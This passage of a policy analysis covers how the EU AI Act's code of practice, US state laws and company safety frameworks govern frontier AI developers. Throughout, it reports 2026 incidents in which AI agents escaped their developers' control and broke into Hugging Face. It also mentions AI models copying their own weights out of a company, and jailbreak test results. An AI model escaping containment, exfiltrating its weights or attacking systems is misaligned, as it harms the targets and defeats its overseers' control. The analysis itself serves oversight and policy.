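| Form of cooperation | Effect on the race | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents to each other | Small | Low, if reports leave out business plans |
| Testing each other's models | Small | Low, if testers protect what they learn |
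| Sharing safety methods | Some, because safety becomes cheaper | Low to moderate |
| Pooling computing power for safety work | Some | Moderate |
| Setting common safety standards | Moderate, if companies follow them | Moderate, because standards can shut out small rivals |
| Pausing together when a model crosses a danger threshold | Large | High |

The kinds of cooperation that would slow the race most are also the hardest to defend in court. Legal fears have not stopped AI companies from cooperating in milder ways. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share safety information, and Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models that summer.

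Felstead accepts that some of the fear may be unfounded but argues that it can still discourage useful work. In 2024 Anthropic asked US regulators to explain what safety cooperation the law allowed. That year the two federal antitrust agencies also withdrew their joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had recognized that such collaboration could benefit consumers. Felstead wants new guidance and possibly legislation, modelled on existing arrangements for joint research and information sharing.

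A broad exemption would be risky because developers could use it to exclude a cheaper rival or share release dates. A narrower one could cover only pauses that begin after a published danger threshold is reached, last for a fixed time and are approved by an independent body. Companies would give their confidential evidence to that body and would not discuss prices or products with each other. Each developer could still refuse to pause. A law requiring the same pause of every developer would avoid both problems, because companies obeying it would not be conspiring to restrict supply and could not gain by staying out.

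## Laws that require safeguards

No government has yet required every developer to pause at the same danger threshold. The European Union comes closest with its AI Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply. Some US states have passed narrower laws. The US federal government has relied mainly on voluntary arrangements with developers, apart from the export order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June.

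### Who the EU rules cover

The AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. Its strictest duties concern models with "systemic risk", which roughly means risk from abilities at or beyond the current frontier. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Its safety and security chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only models with systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories face less paperwork and have more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance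 in other ways. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to between five and 15 companies. They warned that the computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, many of them well behind the frontier, and urged the Commission to update it.

### What signatories agree to do

Each signatory must set a security goal that names the attackers its defences should stop, including insiders and outside criminals. The chapter defines the criminals as the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. These are close to the attackers that RAND's SL3 should stop. The chapter does not name states, but a developer must also plan for any other attackers it expects, given what its models can do. If a model would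 obviously interest a foreign intelligence agency, those attackers almost certainly include one.

The requirement on insiders could be awkward for Anthropic. The security standard in its August risk report leaves out sophisticated insiders, but the chapter's definition of insider threats explicitly includes senior managers, researchers, and AI models that try to copy their own weights out of the company.

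To meet the goal, signatories keep a register of every device that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, check the backgrounds of people who could access them, and run models inside sandboxes. A company can replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same purpose.

A model is exempt from the security rules if it is less capable than a model anyone can download. This makes some sense, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one he can get for free. But each strong open-weight release, such as Kimi K3, removes the duty to guard every weaker closed model. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a closed model that is weaker overall but better at one dangerous task, such as writing exploits.

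Before releasing a model, a signatory must assess at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable under criteria it wrote itself. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and may have to withhold or recall the model.

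This rule resembles the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped from its own policy in February, so Anthropic still has a similar duty as a signatory. But each company writes its own test of what is acceptable, so the rule will stop a developer only if it admits that its model fails that test or the Commission overrules the developer.

The chapter requires safeguards that withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning well enough, given how the company distributes the model. Misuse classifiers may be enough for a hosted model. This requirement is harder to meet for an open-weight model, because users can easily remove its refusal training. The chapter gives offering a model only to vetted users as an example of a suitable safeguard, but doesn't require it. The chapter does very little for competition. It lists concentrated power among many risks to consider, but not among the four that every signatory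 must assess.

### Reports to the AI Office

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives a report on each model by the time it goes on sale. The developer does not need the Office's approval. The developer can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies a shorter version without delay and the Office believes it is acting in good faith. If Anthropic had taken all 15 days for Fable 5, which it released on 9 June, the full report could have arrived on 30 June, the day the US government lifted its order against the model.

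Signatories must also report serious incidents by a deadline that depends on the harm:

| What the model led to | Days allowed for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 |
| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 |

The deadline runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents on 20 July, more than a week after the attack began, so its first report would have been due on 25 July if the code applied. A developer with poor monitoring can therefore report an incident later than one that notices immediately. The chapter partly addresses this by requiring companies to look for incidents, including in press reports and social media posts.

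### What the Commission has enforced

The duties on developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It can now demand information, test a model, require safeguards and have a model withdrawn or recalled, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with €50 billion in sales could owe €1.5 billion. The Commission says it will try technical discussions first and use these powers if they are not enough.

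Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Some sent to developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, but dates the requests to 29 August.

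The Hugging Face break-in happened three weeks before the powers took effect, and critics thought Europe was slow to react. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. Tech Policy Press reports that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, described Europe's response as silence. Benifei's complaint does not show that OpenAI broke the code, which gave it five days to report.

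On 9 October the Commission held a special meeting of its scientific panel about incidents in which developers lost control of models. Within days, the AI Office was reported to have asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Constantin (2026) relayed that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* but had not verified it. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments. It sent each company two requests and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

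Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December, cited unnamed sources as saying that the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had questioned the two companies but had not fined either.

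California has gone further by suing OpenAI. A lawsuit can take years, but it may reveal more than a regulator's questions do, since a court can order a company to hand over internal records.

### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

The Commission may have trouble punishing either company, because the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal experts doubt the Act applies to the summer's incidents.

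According to a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission will not apply the rules to a model during testing. But it will apply them if the model escapes and affects the EU market, as it believes happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources argued instead that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research.

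The official's reading suits the purpose of the law, because an agent that breaks into a company does the same damage whether or not its developer has started selling it. But under that reading, the duty to contain a model would begin only after containment had failed. The second argument avoids this problem but is harder to reconcile with an exemption for research.

The Commission may not need to decide this question for every model. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never going on sale. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and outside researchers were testing Sol that summer as one of OpenAI's main models. If Sol was already on the EU market when the attack began, OpenAI would find it harder to rely on the exemption for Sol's role.

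A formal case would also have political drawbacks, because both companies under scrutiny are American and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

### What the United States requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, including when they use models internally. They must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales.

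New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It places similar duties on large developers but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, which begin in 2028.

The federal measures so far are voluntary. An executive order in June 2026 set up a way for developers to give the government access to models before release, but does not require it. In September, six companies signed the White House accord, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. The Frontier Act is still a proposal.

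| Measure | Safeguards it reaches | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code | Security and robustness; restricted access as an option | The Act does; the code is voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Security and robustness, through the developer's own framework | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Security and robustness, through the developer's own plan | From January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Checks on safeguards, through audits | Yes, with audits from 2028 |
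| Executive order of June 2026 | Robustness, if government testers find weaknesses in time | No |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Internal controls and outside checks on them | No |
| Frontier Act | Depends on the final text | Not yet law |

The measures in force do little to preserve competition, which governments leave mainly to antitrust law. The measures also do little to restrict access. A developer can usually decide who can use a model's dangerous abilities, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their cyber models.

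### How good are the frameworks?

California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so the law is only as strict as the framework the developer writes. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored the frameworks of 12 companies to find out what the companies promise.

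It used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four groups with equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. One criterion is whether a company defines the most risk it will accept, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Each framework received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A firm commitment ("we will") scored higher than a loose one ("we may consider").

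The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, while Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. No company committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk that it had not already listed, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where companies could borrow methods such as audit committees from other industries. Stelling and colleagues do not think the industry could reach 100% today.

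The scores have some weaknesses. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%. The study also covers Anthropic's policy of May 2025, from before the company dropped its promise to pause, so the current policy might score differently. Reasonable people could also disagree about whether a vague passage deserves 25% or 50%.

A more basic limit is that a company's framework does not show what the company actually does. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. A company with good practices but a brief framework would score too low. The criteria also do not measure quality, so a developer gets credit for setting a danger threshold even if it is too high to be useful.

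The "risk treatment" score in this table covers promised safeguards such as information security and misuse filters. FAR.AI's jailbreak tests from summer 2026 offer a rough check on whether the scores are meaningful.

| Developer | Overall framework score | Risk treatment score | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 0 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 18 |
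| xAI | 16% | 5% | 63 |

The companies that promised more also had models that were harder to jailbreak. Four companies are too few to prove a connection, and having a large safety team may explain both results. But the scores predicted containment poorly. The two companies with the best frameworks also had the best-known break-ins of 2026, partly because they disclosed them in detail.

Enforcing a company's own framework also gives the company a reason to promise less. California may be able to fine a developer that commits to pausing at a certain threshold and then continues, but a developer that says only that it may consider pausing has almost nothing to violate. Lawmakers can avoid this by specifying the minimum a framework must contain. Both SB 53 and the EU code do so, the EU code in more detail.

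### Do rules freeze weak standards?

Critics of regulation worry that lawmakers will write today's methods into law, and that companies will then do only what the law requires even after better methods appear. The EU's computing threshold shows how a rule can become outdated. It made sense when few models exceeded it, but it will increasingly cover models that pose no special danger.

Most of the safety chapter is less vulnerable to this. It generally sets objectives, lets companies choose other ways to meet them and often demands the "state of the art", which changes as research advances. CSET judged that the chapter went far beyond what the industry was doing. The voluntary standards were also weak, according to the framework scores, so a minimum that required only what some rival had already promised would force nearly every company to improve.

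The objection is more persuasive about timing. The chapter's lead drafters suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. If models' cyber abilities keep doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, they will double about five times between reviews. The AI Office will have to keep the rules current through guidance in the meantime.

### Do rules protect large companies from competition?

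A safety report costs roughly the same to write whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Such fixed costs burden small developers more and could drive some out of the market, which would weaken competition as a safeguard.

In the invented example of the leader and the follower, the leader broke even at $4 per million tokens and the follower, which sold a quarter as much, at $2.80. If compliance cost each of them $20 million, the leader's break-even price would rise to $4.02 and the follower's to $2.88. The follower's compliance cost per token would be four times the leader's, but it could still easily undercut the leader. A company with a tenth of the follower's sales would have to raise its price by 80 cents.

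Lawmakers have tried to reduce the burden on small companies. SB 53 applies its strictest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU chapter lets small and medium-sized companies submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations. Such exceptions are sensible when they reduce paperwork but risky when they weaken the safeguards themselves, since a small company can publish a dangerous model.

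One feature of the chapter does favour established developers. A company can skip some of the work if a new model is no riskier than one that has already passed a full assessment and the company knows the older model in detail. A developer with several models on the market can often use one of its own for comparison. A newcomer has none, and it can't inspect a rival's closed model. The Commission could narrow this advantage by listing open-weight models that are acceptable for comparison.

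### Can a regulator see what it needs to?

The EU and California both depend heavily on what developers tell them. A company cannot report an incident it misses, and may not be caught if it hides one. A regulator that relied on OpenAI's reports would not have learned of the Hugging Face break-in until 55 days after the company's agents first got onto the internet.

To learn more, the EU's AI Office can demand documents and test models itself. Signatories must also normally bring in outside evaluators. The Commission has opened channels for public complaints, for companies that build on someone else's model, and for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel could be especially useful because employees can now use it when their managers ignore a warning. An OpenAI team had noticed the agents' behaviour in May, but the warning did not reach the right people.

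Using these powers takes skilled people, and the AI Office has few of them. Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before its powers took effect. In one spring, Anthropic moved more engineers to security, reliability and privacy work than the Office had staff. The lead drafters of the chapter wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. A later report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The drafters also urged the Commission to pay technical staff much more and hire them faster, as the UK's AISI does.

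More staff would not be enough if they saw only what companies chose to send. Testing a finished model would not have revealed the warnings of May and June, which were in OpenAI's internal records. Auditors could examine such records, so Illinois's audit requirement may matter more than its late start suggests. Much will depend on who decides what the auditor can read. An auditor with legal authority should be able to refuse restrictions like OpenAI's reported limit on the dates its invited investigators could examine.
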